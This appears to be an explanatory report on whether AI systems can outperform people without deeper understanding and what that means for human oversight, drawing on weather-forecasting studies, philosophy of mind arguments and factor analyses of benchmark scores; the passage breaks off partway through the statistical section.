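# Can AI outperform people without understanding more than they do, and does it matter for human oversight?

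## What the question means and the argument it tests

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means setting an AI system's task, judging what it produces, noticing when it goes wrong, and correcting or stopping it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that many fields now regard it as a critical, perhaps final, safeguard. Oversight is easiest to justify when the overseer could do the job better than the AI system, but for a growing number of tasks people no longer can. Some researchers hold, however, that AI systems reach their results with a shallower understanding of the subject than people have. If these researchers are right, people might remain the better overseers even of systems that outperform them.

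Weather forecasting illustrates the question. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts produces its established forecasts by using the equations of atmospheric physics to calculate how the weather will change step by step. The newer AI models are neural networks, programs with many adjustable numbers that training tunes on past weather until the forecasts score well. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these models with the Centre's ensemble, a set of physics runs that together give a range of possible outcomes, for temperatures over land in 2022. Three days ahead, the better AI model improved on the physics ensemble by 25% on a standard score for probability forecasts. When a place broke its heat record, the temperature was above every run in the physics ensemble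 39 to 45% of the time, compared with 9 to 17% for the better AI model.

Physics-based models might have been expected to forecast record heat better than AI models, since the local history holds no precedent for it, and some earlier studies found that they did. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) describes how far those studies conflict. Wessel and colleagues blame unlike comparisons, because many AI models produce an average over possible outcomes, which will look less extreme than a single run of a physics model. Their own test covers one year, and the AI models still start from the Centre's physics-based estimate of the current atmosphere. A statistical correction also brings the physics ensemble's misses down to the AI level, though the ensemble still has worse overall scores. Even so, the AI model gives the better forecast, though it offers no explanation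 of why a heatwave builds or what would have weakened it, which a meteorologist can give.

### Two readings of "exceeding human understanding"

The claim that AI exceeds human understanding can mean that AI understands more than people do, or that its work goes beyond what people can understand. Either can be true without the other, though people often confuse them.

Suppose an AI system found a theory of heatwaves deeper than any in the textbooks and taught it to meteorologists within a single term. The system would have understood more than they did, but they could have understood all of its work. Something like this has happened between people. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, recall how Johannes Kepler reduced two decades of planetary observations to three laws, and Isaac Newton's laws then covered moons, comets and tides as well. Each advance in understanding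 also made the subject easier to teach.

A system could hold an enormous store of correct answers without the reasons for them. People might never make sense of it, even though it need not understand anything they don't. Queloz and Beckmann describe a milder and more realistic case, which they call "opaque understanding", in which a model predicts very well but is too complicated for anyone to inspect or teach. They place many deep learning systems in this category, along with large climate models. A climate model is a useful example because nobody is tempted to think that it understands the climate better than climatologists do.

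The second reading also has to specify what people cannot understand. People can understand a forecast of 40 degrees on Tuesday even if they don't understand the computation behind it. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, distinguish understanding a phenomenon from understanding how an AI system generates its outputs. They cite earlier philosophical work arguing that people can learn about a phenomenon from a model without following every detail of its calculation. A result that nobody has understood yet may still be intelligible, in the sense that people could come to understand it with enough time and help.

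### What it is to understand something

Philosophers usually start from the idea that understanding a thing means seeing how its parts fit together, but they disagree about nearly everything beyond that. The most useful account of the disagreement for this report is *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists. It uses two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time.

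The first program, LOOK-UP, stores a table of the distances objects were observed to fall in one second, two seconds and so on. It gets 83% of the answers right on a certain test. The second, EQUATION, computes *d* = 0.5 × *g* × *t*², where *d* is the distance, *t* is the time and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared on Earth. For two seconds, that gives 0.5 × 9.8 × 4 = 19.6 metres. The formula leaves out air resistance, so some of its answers are wrong, and EQUATION scores 76% on the same test. Which program understands falling objects more deeply?

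On a *model-based* account, understanding depends on what is inside a system, such as a world model, which is an internal representation that mirrors how some part of the world works. EQUATION then understands more than LOOK-UP despite its lower score, because it represents how distance depends on time and gravity, while LOOK-UP has only a list. Such accounts are hard to apply because researchers often have to infer what is inside a system from its behaviour. A representation that never affects behaviour also hardly seems to count as understanding.

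*Ability-based* accounts define understanding by what a system can do. If the ability in question is the score on that one test, LOOK-UP understands more, because it scores 83 to EQUATION's 76. But Huili Chen and colleagues observe that researchers usually treat a test as a sample of some wider ability, and often add unfamiliar cases. Given a time of 2.5 seconds, which is missing from the table, LOOK-UP has nothing to return and EQUATION gives 30.6 metres. The formula also works for the Moon if *g* is set to the Moon's value. So an ability-based account can also favour EQUATION if the test includes cases outside the table.

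Two further requirements could be added to either account. The first is that the model or ability must have come from contact with the thing understood. LOOK-UP meets this requirement very directly if its entries record real falls, but it may understand no more than those falls in the air where they were recorded. The example leaves EQUATION's history open, though the formula itself suggests that somebody's measurements shaped it, and it could support a broader claim to understand gravity. The requirement therefore doesn't consistently favor either program. The second is conscious experience, which may matter for understanding grief or love. It doesn't readily settle whether either program understands, and there is no accepted way to measure it.

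The useful notion of understanding for questions about oversight combines the first two accounts. In this sense, someone understands a subject when they grasp how its parts depend on one another well enough to say what would happen if something changed. Their understanding is deep when it rests on a few general principles and applies to unfamiliar cases.

Queloz and Beckmann define depth of understanding mathematically. *L*(*M*) is the number of bits needed to state a model *M*, and *L*(*D*|*M*) is the number needed to record the data *D* given the model, which is the total surprisal of the data under *M*. A good model keeps *L*(*D*|*M*) + λ*L*(*M*) small on new data, where λ sets how much weight simplicity gets relative to predictive power. By their definition, understanding is deeper when the model is more compressed, more accurate on new data and more widely applicable.

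For the falling objects, all of these favour EQUATION. In the weather case, the AI model surprises us less often, but the physical principles fit in a textbook and apply to other planets, so who understands the weather more deeply depends on λ. Queloz and Beckmann let λ vary with context, and they attribute part of the human preference for compact principles to the social need to show others that we understand, and to teach them. We should therefore be a little careful about crediting people with greater depth because their knowledge comes as principles, since some of the difference may reflect what is short enough to explain in conversation.

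### What an overseer has to do

Oversight involves several tasks, not all of which require the same understanding. Gaube and colleagues give the example of an AI tool that checks head scans for bleeding and highlights suspect regions, while radiologists make the final decisions.

Somebody first has to specify what the tool is for and how to weigh a missed bleed against an unnecessary operation. This requires understanding what patients and doctors need, but almost no knowledge of neural networks. It is also more work than it sounds. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that anyone who has outsourced a software project knows how much of the effort goes into stating the requirements unambiguously.

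The next step is judging the output. A radiologist needs medical understanding to do this, because it means reading the scan. In other fields, people can verify an output, or establish that it is correct, without understanding the subject. Anyone can check Tuesday's temperature forecast by reading a thermometer on Tuesday, and a proof checker, a program that mechanically tests each step of a formal proof, can show whether a theorem follows. The judge needs to understand the subject mainly when no such test exists or its result would come too late.

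Anticipating an AI system's failures requires knowledge of the system itself. An excellent radiologist may have no idea what an AI tool will do when the hospital buys a new scanner. Her medical knowledge helps her recognise a bad result when she sees one, but to predict it she needs to know what the tool relies on or have a long record of its errors. Emergency controls also depend on anticipating failure. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that a kill-switch works only if somebody has foreseen and specified the events that should trigger it, and that rolling a system back requires a clearly defined safe state to return to.

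Last, the overseer must be able to intervene. Gaube and colleagues hold that this takes both enough understanding to recognise when action is needed and enough control to carry it out. Once the decision is made, switching a system off may take very little understanding, while repairing it can take a great deal. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), governance frameworks call for overseers to understand a system's capacities and limits and to interpret its outputs, but include little about whether anyone can realistically do so at each decision point.

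An overseer may therefore be strong on one kind of understanding and weak on another, whether of the subject, the system or the purpose of the work. The claim that people "understand more" is usually about the subject, but understanding the system matters at least as much for anticipating failure.

### The oversight argument

The case for a lasting human advantage can be put in this way:

1. AI systems can reach broad competence, that is, high performance across many different kinds of task, without deep understanding.
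2. People have the deeper understanding.
3. Oversight depends on understanding more than on performance.

So people keep an edge in overseeing systems that outperform them.

This argument is a reconstruction. Each part has defenders, or at least writers who lean towards it, but none of the writers below makes the whole argument. The first premise is also weaker than the argument needs. The conclusion is about the systems now in use, and even if AI *can* become broadly competent without deep understanding, those systems may not have done so.

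By late 2026, AI's competence is hard to dispute. AI weather models forecast even record heat better than the established physics-based ensemble. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts with supporting proof files, as Zhu and colleagues recount. Performance remains uneven, and people have beaten even superhuman Go programs by finding their weaknesses.

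Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, is the clearest recent defender of the first premise. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), she argues that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, only appear to understand language as people do. She points out that a model may solve an advanced problem but fail an elementary one, or answer a question correctly in one wording but not in another. She also cites a 2018 network that classified skin lesions very accurately, in part by detecting rulers, which appeared more often in photographs of malignant lesions. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, Harvard researcher Keyon Vafa similarly describes a model that gave accurate directions around Manhattan 99% of the time, although the map his team reconstructed from its answers included roads that don't exist.

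These cases show that a model can score well with a poor understanding of its task. But the skin and street models were narrow, and several of the language model failures Mitchell describes date from 2025 or earlier. The cases are therefore better evidence that this can happen than that it happens in the broad systems of late 2026.

Chen, Belkin and colleagues take the opposite view in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026. According to Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego, where the four work, they rank the evidence in tiers and find that leading language models already meet the first two: ordinary conversation, and expert performance such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems in several fields. In passages quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they argue that we infer other people's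 understanding from their behaviour, without looking inside their heads, and should treat machines the same way. They also count a system as having a world model if it can answer what-if questions correctly. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) argues separately for a compatible conclusion, that deep learning systems often achieve a systematic understanding of at least some properties of real systems.

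The philosopher Tim Maudlin, replying on Daily Nous, objects that a large enough look-up table could pass any typed test and nobody would call it intelligent. How an answer was produced is therefore also evidence. Similarly, a shopper who knows that convincing fake fruit is around has good reason to stop trusting a quick glance. This is the same dispute as the one over LOOK-UP and EQUATION: the *Nature* article takes an ability-based view, while Maudlin asks about the mechanism. More benchmark scores will not settle the dispute, but tests on unfamiliar cases and direct study of the models' internals could narrow it.

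Mitchell is more tentative about the second premise. She writes that people seek out information and intervene in the world, and that whatever internal models AI systems have are not like ours. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in late 2025 that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people". François Chollet, an AI researcher, gave the idea a theoretical basis in 2019 by defining intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and its experience. On that definition, a high score achieved with vast amounts of data is weak evidence of intelligence. The *Nature* paper replies that a chess master who needed ten years to learn is as good a player as one who needed a single year. That seems right about their chess, but it leaves open how each would cope with a new game, and an overseer has to worry about how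 AI copes with new situations.

The human side of the comparison needs the same scrutiny. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) reject the *Nature* verdict on AI, but also deny that human intelligence is general. They argue that people are good at the things that mattered for their survival and cannot perceive their own blind spots. Fair testing is also hard because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns, one can too easily read human traits into a model or dismiss a capacity because it does not look human. "People" is also vague, since it can mean a whole profession or one person. The medical profession as a whole may understand bleeding in the brain far better than any scanning tool does, but whoever is on duty has to oversee the tool.

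No one cited here asserts the third premise outright, but Queloz and Beckmann give the best reason to believe something close to it. They propose that we care about understanding because it is a practical sign of robust competence, which survives a change of conditions and which past performance shows only in small part. Their point is about whom to trust with a task, but it extends naturally to overseers, who are needed when conditions change. The ruler in the skin photographs is a reason for caution, though. Any dermatologist knows that rulers do not cause cancer, yet the people who trained the network still missed the association at first. Their knowledge of the subject did not help until someone looked at what the network was using.

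Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to the conclusion, but by different reasoning. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying tasks for AI and controlling it. For that control they rely on engineering, including audits, monitoring, fail-safes that return a system to a safe state, strict limits on access, and formal verification of critical code. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they add that people can control AI without first giving it the right aims, and that this is not especially hard. They also deny that AI is in any useful sense more intelligent than people working with AI. If they are right, people could keep control even if the first two premises were false. The third premise would also lose much of its force, because good tools would do some of what the argument relies on deep understanding to do.

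Zhu and colleagues defend the weaker claim that people would still have a role, which is easy to confuse with having an advantage over AI. They imagine a task in which AI produces and verifies results more reliably without human help. Even then, they argue, people would need to understand enough to choose goals, weigh trade-offs and answer for the consequences. But people could have this role and still be worse than the AI at catching its mistakes.

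Even if all three premises are true, they might not be enough, because none of them addresses the second reading of "exceeding human understanding." A system could understand less than its overseers and still produce work that they cannot follow in the time they have. The two camps disagree less on this point than they appear to. Leon Bergen, one of the *Nature* authors, told Johnson that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded, and that this gap matters more as the systems grow more capable.

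## Philosophical arguments on performance without understanding

The look-up table that Maudlin raised against the *Nature* article goes back at least to 1956, when the computing pioneers Claude Shannon and John McCarthy discussed a machine with a stored response to every possible input. They pointed out that it would pass Alan Turing's test for thinking, although it would hardly be thinking in the ordinary sense. In Turing's test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. If such a machine is possible, then a machine can perform perfectly without understanding anything, and the first premise of the oversight argument is true at least in principle. For an overseer, it matters more whether the premise is true of a machine that somebody could build.

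### Block's table

The philosopher Ned Block turned the idea into an argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He starts with every conversation that two people could type in an hour. The number is finite because English has a finite number of words and people can type only so fast. A large and clever team picks out the conversations in which the second speaker always replies sensibly, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine only searches this list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation that begins with that sentence and prints the next line. When the judge answers, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on until the hour is up.

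The machine can reply sensibly to anything the judge might type, but in Block's view it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. He excludes only processes like the table search, and would call Martians intelligent even if their minds worked on quite different principles from ours. He admits that he can't say exactly what kind of richer processing is needed for intelligence.

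To show that people already use the word "intelligent" this way, Block describes a man called Jones who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones copies the first grandmaster's move on the second board, waits for the reply, and copies it back on the first. Anyone who finds out how he does it will stop admiring his chess. Jones can keep up his performance only while both grandmasters stay at their boards, so someone who knew his method could predict a failure that no one could foresee from records of his games.

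Drew McDermott (2013) offers a strong reply in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. If cognitive scientists one day wrote a program that models a human mind, automatic rules for rewriting programs could convert it into a table that gives the same replies, without a team of clever people having to think them up. McDermott argues that anyone who would credit the original program with mental states should credit the table with them as well. He thinks people dismiss the table too quickly because they look at the trivial search routine instead of the table as a whole. His argument is a good reason to doubt that the table *obviously* lacks intelligence, but one could also say that only the original program was intelligent and the table just records its replies.

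### The size of the table and the need to compress

The argument looks very different once we count the entries. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, possible 20-word inputs, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of these inputs are gibberish, but excluding them still leaves an enormous number. Block cites an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. If only 10¹⁵ of them make sense, which he calls an arbitrary guess, and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations.

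In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculates how long a lookup table of stored replies could sustain a conversation. He conservatively estimates that speech carries 5 bits of information per word at 200 words per minute, or about 16.7 bits per second. The table needs room for every possible conversation, so each extra second multiplies its size by 2^16.7, or about 100,000. A store of *N* bits therefore lasts for log₂(*N*)/16.7 seconds. A table that filled the whole universe, with one bit in each of the smallest volumes physicists use, would last about 37 seconds. If the universe were ten times older, and so a thousand times larger by volume, the table would last a little over half a second longer. A ball of storage one mile in radius, with a more reasonable trillion bits per cubic centimetre, would last 5.6 seconds.

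Block knew that his machine was far too large to build and replied that it only has to be logically possible. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies, and a single imaginary counterexample is enough to defeat a definition. Shieber agrees with him about that. But someone deciding how far to trust an actual AI system doesn't need a definition of intelligence, so it is enough for her that no table that could be built would do what the system does.

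Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, therefore proposes a slightly stricter standard, under which an agent is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone says without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block had already objected that a similar amendment concedes his point, because it adds a condition about the machine's insides. Shieber's standard does concede the point, but an overseer can tell from the laws of physics that the condition holds, without opening the machine.

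Shieber also explains how a limited test can be evidence of a general capacity. Suppose a system can answer fewer than half of all possible questions. The chance that it will get more than three quarters of *k* randomly chosen questions right is below *e*^(−*k*/16), which for 100 questions is about 1 in 500. This bound assumes that the test draws evenly from all the questions the system might face, but an overseer is often most concerned about cases that nobody thought to sample, such as scans from a hospital's new machine. A short, fixed test also gives much less protection against memorising, because a system can pass a benchmark of 1,000 questions that has leaked onto the internet by using a table with only 1,000 entries.

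Large language models memorise some of their training text word for word. But Millière and Buckner point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) that these models are not literally Block's machine, because they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. Any system that deals with open-ended questions has to compress, generating its answers from something far smaller than a list of them.

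Compression alone isn't enough for understanding, because some very small programs can respond to anything without understanding it. Block describes one that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist, in about two hundred lines of code. It searches for keywords and ranks them, so it answers a remark about a father who fears everybody with a question about the father. When it finds no keyword, it returns to something the user said earlier or uses a stock phrase. The program can respond to any of the 10⁸⁰ inputs, and people who weren't trying to expose its limits often took it seriously.

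A compact rule can give good answers and still rely on the wrong feature. "A ruler in the photograph means cancer" is very short, and it worked fairly well on the skin pictures that Mitchell described. Queloz and Beckmann's definition of depth therefore requires accuracy on new data and wide application as well as brevity. In an earlier paper, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), they reserve the term "principled understanding" for a model that stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact mechanism that connects them. They hold that language models can contain such mechanisms alongside cruder heuristics. If so, the counting argument rules out the table, but we can't use it to determine whether a model has found the principle behind a particular subject or a collection of useful shortcuts.

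### The Chinese Room

Some philosophers would deny that a program can understand anything, however well it compresses. John Searle (1980) gives the best-known argument in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. His immediate target was a Yale program that answered questions about simple stories. In one example, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate it, but readers know that he didn't. The program could also answer correctly because it stored a description of what usually happens in restaurants.

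Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing. He has rules in English for matching the second batch to the first, and for sending back certain symbols in response to the third. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and call what he sends back answers. With practice and better rules, his answers become as good as a native speaker's, yet he still doesn't understand a word of the story. He argues that a computer running such a program has nothing he lacks, so it doesn't understand the story either. A program on its own has syntax, which is a set of rules for arranging symbols, but no semantics, which would connect the symbols to what they mean.

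Searle says that brains are machines that think, and that a machine made of other materials might think too if it had the same causal powers as a brain. He denies only that running the right program could be sufficient for thinking.

Defenders of AI usually answer that the man is only one part of the room, and that the whole system, with its rule books and scratch paper, may understand Chinese even though he does not. Searle replies that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors, so that the entire system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Here Searle assumes that the man would know about any understanding going on inside him, which his opponents dispute. He complains that they beg the question by insisting that the system must understand, but he comes close to begging it himself by assuming that it doesn't.

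Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* argues that large language models have made Searle's thought experiment outdated. During training, a model gives each word a position in a space with thousands of dimensions, where "shoe" lies closer to "boot" than to "tree". The rules in Searle's room contain no such map of meanings. Models that also process images can connect the word "apple" to a picture of an apple. The article shows that language models work very differently from the Yale program, but it doesn't show that this difference would have changed Searle's mind. His argument covers any program, and a man in a room could do the arithmetic on word positions by hand without knowing what the words meant. Searle also considered a robot with a television camera, and answered that the man would receive its pictures as more symbols.

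Searle also anticipated the argument, made again in *Nature* in 2026, that we judge other people's understanding by their behaviour and should judge computers in the same way. He replied that he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. That may well be a fair reply in the philosophy of mind, but it doesn't show that understanding gives people an advantage in overseeing AI. By Searle's own description, the answers from the room are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, so a native speaker who checked them would find no more mistakes than in another native speaker's answers. If understanding in Searle's sense can be completely absent without making any answer worse, having it won't help anyone to catch a bad answer.

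### Competence without comprehension

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the phrase "competence without comprehension" to argue for something other than the first premise, though it sounds like a summary of it. Before electronic computers, "computer" was a job title for people who had to know some arithmetic. Turing saw that their work could be broken down into steps so simple that a machine could do them without knowing what arithmetic is. Dennett found the same lesson in Charles Darwin's theory, which explains how natural selection produces skilful animals without an intelligent designer.

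In a Big Think talk, Dennett says that comprehension is an effect of many competences. Most people suppose the reverse, that comprehension comes first and produces competence. If he is right, a system needs nothing beyond its competences in order to understand. A single competence may involve no understanding, but as a system gains more of them and they begin to work together, it comes to understand more. His view therefore gives little support to the hope that AI can keep becoming more competent while its comprehension stays at zero.

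Critics can fairly object that Dennett doesn't tell us which competences add up to comprehension, or how many it takes. His favourite examples are also narrow. A termite colony can build an elaborate mound without any termite understanding architecture, but it can't adapt the design to a new building material or explain what thicker walls would do. These examples show that *some* competence can exist without comprehension, but the first premise is about broad competence. To assess that premise, we need to know what understanding would add.

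### Understanding as an ability or as a grasp of explanations

Alison Hills, a philosopher at Oxford, gives one of the most specific answers: understanding why something happened means having a certain kind of control over the link between the event and its reason. Suppose a heatwave was especially severe because the dry soil held less water to evaporate, so more of the sun's energy warmed the air. Someone who understands this can follow another person's explanation of it and explain it in her own words. If she is told that the soil is dry, she can work out that the heat will probably be worse, and if she is told about the heat, she can suggest dry soil as a reason. She can do the same for similar cases, such as a region with heavy irrigation.

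The philosopher James Woodward emphasizes the last of these abilities. As Chen and colleagues explain, he thinks the metaphor of "seeing" how things fit together rests on the ability to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. A person who knows only that the soil was dry and the heat severe can't say what would have happened if it had rained all spring.

If understanding consists of abilities like these, it is a kind of competence. A system can forecast temperatures very well without these abilities, as the AI weather models do. But a system that could also explain a heatwave, predict what a wet spring would have changed, and apply the same reasoning to an unfamiliar region would, on this view, understand the weather. The first premise therefore becomes harder to defend as "broad competence" covers more abilities. If the term covers the ones that Hills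 and Woodward describe, broad competence without any understanding is impossible by definition, except perhaps for Block's table, which would have an entry for every what-if question.

Differences of degree remain, and they can be large. A system may handle changes to the soil but not to the wind, or answer well until somebody rewords the question. Millière and Buckner observe that failures on trivial variations suggest earlier success did not reflect real competence, though they add that a system can also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. A defender of the first premise can therefore still say that AI understands less deeply than people, but has to name the abilities that are missing or weak. Whether AI has those abilities is an empirical question rather than one about the nature of machines, and the answer may change with the next model.

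Other philosophers tie understanding more closely to explanation, and their accounts seem to leave a wider gap between performance and understanding. Michael Strevens holds that understanding a phenomenon requires grasping a correct scientific explanation of it. Jonathan Kvanvig holds that understanding a subject means grasping the explanatory and conceptual links between pieces of information about it. Stephen Grimm, one of Huili Chen's co-authors, treats understanding as a kind of knowledge of causes that involves more than having the information. For example, a customer in a café may notice somebody's knee hit a table and then a cup spill, but be too absorbed in gossip to connect the two. Kareem Khalifa, the most deflationary of the four, argues that theories of how we know scientific explanations already cover whatever is philosophically important about scientific understanding, so it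 needs no special theory.

On any of these views, a system could predict every heatwave perfectly without understanding one, because prediction alone provides no explanation. Prediction and understanding would then differ in kind. This distinction is much harder to apply to a system that also gives correct explanations when asked. One can say that it merely recites them, as a small child can repeat that faulty wiring burned the house down. We test whether the child is only reciting by asking her what would have happened with better wiring, or whether the neighbours should worry about theirs. In practice, then, the explanation accounts lead to much the same tests as the ability accounts, even though they disagree about what understanding is.

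Explanations also help overseers whether or not the AI system understands them, provided that they are correct. If a forecast of record heat comes with an explanation, a meteorologist can check that as well as the predicted temperature.

### Could consciousness matter to an overseer?

Perhaps people have a conscious experience of understanding that no list of abilities includes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that, for those who reject Searle's way of linking understanding and consciousness, a program might create understanding without consciousness, while a robot might be conscious without understanding language. Chen and colleagues report that philosophers used to dismiss the idea that understanding requires consciousness, but that some now think conscious imagination is essential to it. For example, many people know that the Sun is 1,300,000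 times the size of the Earth, but seeing a bowling ball beside a peppercorn gives them a different and arguably deeper grasp of that fact.

Suppose two overseers check the same scans, but only one is conscious. If they flag the same scans, give the same reasons and react in the same way to a new scanner, the hospital has no reason to prefer either for catching errors. If the conscious overseer does better, perhaps because imagination helps her notice that something looks wrong, her advantage will appear in the results. The hospital can therefore compare how well they oversee without first determining which one is conscious. Nonzero's article makes the related point that nobody can tell whether a computer has experiences, so if understanding is defined to require them, evidence cannot settle whether a computer understands.

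People's own experience helps more with deciding what an AI's work should achieve than with checking whether a result meets an existing specification. A patient knows what a treatment feels like, and someone who has grieved may be better able to judge whether a reply to a mourner is kind. Such experience is evidence about which outcomes are good, so people who have it have a good claim to be consulted, though it doesn't make them better at finding a mistake in a long calculation.

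### What human minds can reach

Philosophers also disagree about whether people could, in principle, come to understand everything that an AI system might produce.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch calls people "universal explainers" and argues that they can in principle understand anything that can be understood. Part of his case comes from the theory of computation. With enough time and memory, one general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, and people can extend their own memory and speed with paper and machines. Deutsch also holds that people can keep inventing new explanations and correcting old ones, with no fixed limit. In his view, a more advanced mind might think faster or remember more, but it could not have an explanation that people could never understand.

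The computational part of Deutsch's argument is not enough on its own. According to Searle, the man in the Chinese Room can carry out every step of a program and still not understand the story. So a person with enough paper could work through whatever an AI system computes and might still not understand it. Deutsch therefore has to rely on his further claim about our power to create explanations, which is attractive but much harder to prove.

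The philosopher Colin McGinn and the linguist Noam Chomsky are more pessimistic. McGinn argued in 1989 that a mind can be "cognitively closed" to part of reality, meaning that it can't form the concepts needed to understand that part. A monkey can't grasp what an electron is, and there may be properties that humans can't grasp either. McGinn suggests that whatever connects the brain to consciousness is one of them. Chomsky distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they are not. He often compares us to rats, which can learn many mazes but not one that requires a turn at every prime-numbered junction.

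Deutsch can reply that rats and monkeys don't make explanations at all, so we can learn little from their limits about creatures that do. McGinn and Chomsky can reply that human brains are evolved organs like any other, so it would be surprising if they had no limits. It is hard to see what evidence would settle the disagreement, because when a question has resisted everyone for centuries, we can't tell whether it is beyond human understanding or we just haven't answered it yet.

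Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a "speed superintelligence" as a mind that does everything a human intellect can do, only much faster. A "quality superintelligence" is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than other animals. This second kind would make the disagreement between Deutsch and McGinn urgent, because it could still teach us whatever it knew, given enough time, if Deutsch is right, but might not be able to if McGinn is.

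Neither answer is much help to an overseer with a deadline. Imagine that an AI system supports a recommendation with an argument of a million steps, each simple enough for a trained person to follow in one minute. Nothing in the argument is beyond human understanding, but reading it would take the overseer a little over eight years, at eight hours a day and 250 days a year. If she has to approve or reject the recommendation by Friday, the argument might as well be one of Chomsky's mysteries. A team could divide up the steps, but somebody would still have to understand how they fit together, and the system may have produced a hundred more recommendations by Friday.

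Deutsch claims that the time people need to understand a result is always finite. But an overseer needs it to be shorter than the time she has. Whether it is depends on things his argument doesn't address: how long the work is, how well someone has explained it, whether she can check it without following all of it, and how soon a wrong decision would do harm. AI systems could therefore outpace their overseers well before Bostrom's quality superintelligence arrives, by doing ordinary reasoning in large enough amounts and at high enough speed.

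## Statistical studies of whether AI ability is one thing or many

Thousands of AI models have been scored on public tests, and these scores are some of the most plentiful evidence about which abilities AI systems have and lack. Psychologists have analysed human test scores in a similar way since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single general intelligence, *g*, explains the pattern. If AI scores follow the same pattern, a model's success on some tasks is evidence about how it will do on others. If knowledge and reasoning scores are only weakly correlated, that would support the claim that AI can perform well without understanding much.

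### How to extract a general factor

The analysis starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test. Researchers rescale each column so that its average is 0 and its variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread, is 1. Then they calculate the correlation between each pair of tests, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together.

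Suppose there are five tests and every pair correlates at 0.82. The correlations form a five-by-five grid with 1 along the diagonal, since each test correlates perfectly with itself, and 0.82 everywhere else. The simplest method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from model to model. The five tests are interchangeable here, so they all get the same weight. Multiplying the grid by a column of five ones gives 1 + 4 × 0.82 = 4.28 in every row, so the grid scales the column by 4.28 without changing its proportions.

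The first *eigenvalue*, 4.28, is the amount of variance the general component captures. The five tests have a total variance of 5, so the component captures 4.28/5, or 86%, of the total. The other four eigenvalues are 0.18 each. If the tests were unrelated, all five eigenvalues would be 1, and no component would capture more than 20%.

Even if the general score explains 86% of the variance, a model's score on a single test can differ noticeably from the prediction. The typical error would be √(1 − 0.856), or 0.38 standard deviations, which is about 8 points on a test where the models' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points.

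Factor analysis is a related method that allows for error in each test. It describes a model's scores as **x** = **Lf** + **e**, where **f** is a short list of hidden factors, **L** gives how strongly each factor is linked to each test, and **e** is the part of each score specific to that test. To choose the number of factors, researchers often compare the real table of scores with random ones, made for example by shuffling each column separately, and keep only the factors that are larger than chance would produce.

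### What the studies found

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), Ilić and Gignac downloaded scores for 3,862 models from the public site Hugging Face and cut the sample to 591 because many were near-copies of one another. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance in scores on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. For comparison, they used figures for people, among whom the general factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance and correlations between mental tests average about 0.45 to 0.50.

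In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for a larger share of the variance, 75%.

The highest figure comes from Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, where the first component captured 90% of the variance. He collected scores for 39 models on 14 tests, though more than half of the table is empty. Only 19 models had scores on all five of his core tests, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and doctoral-level science.

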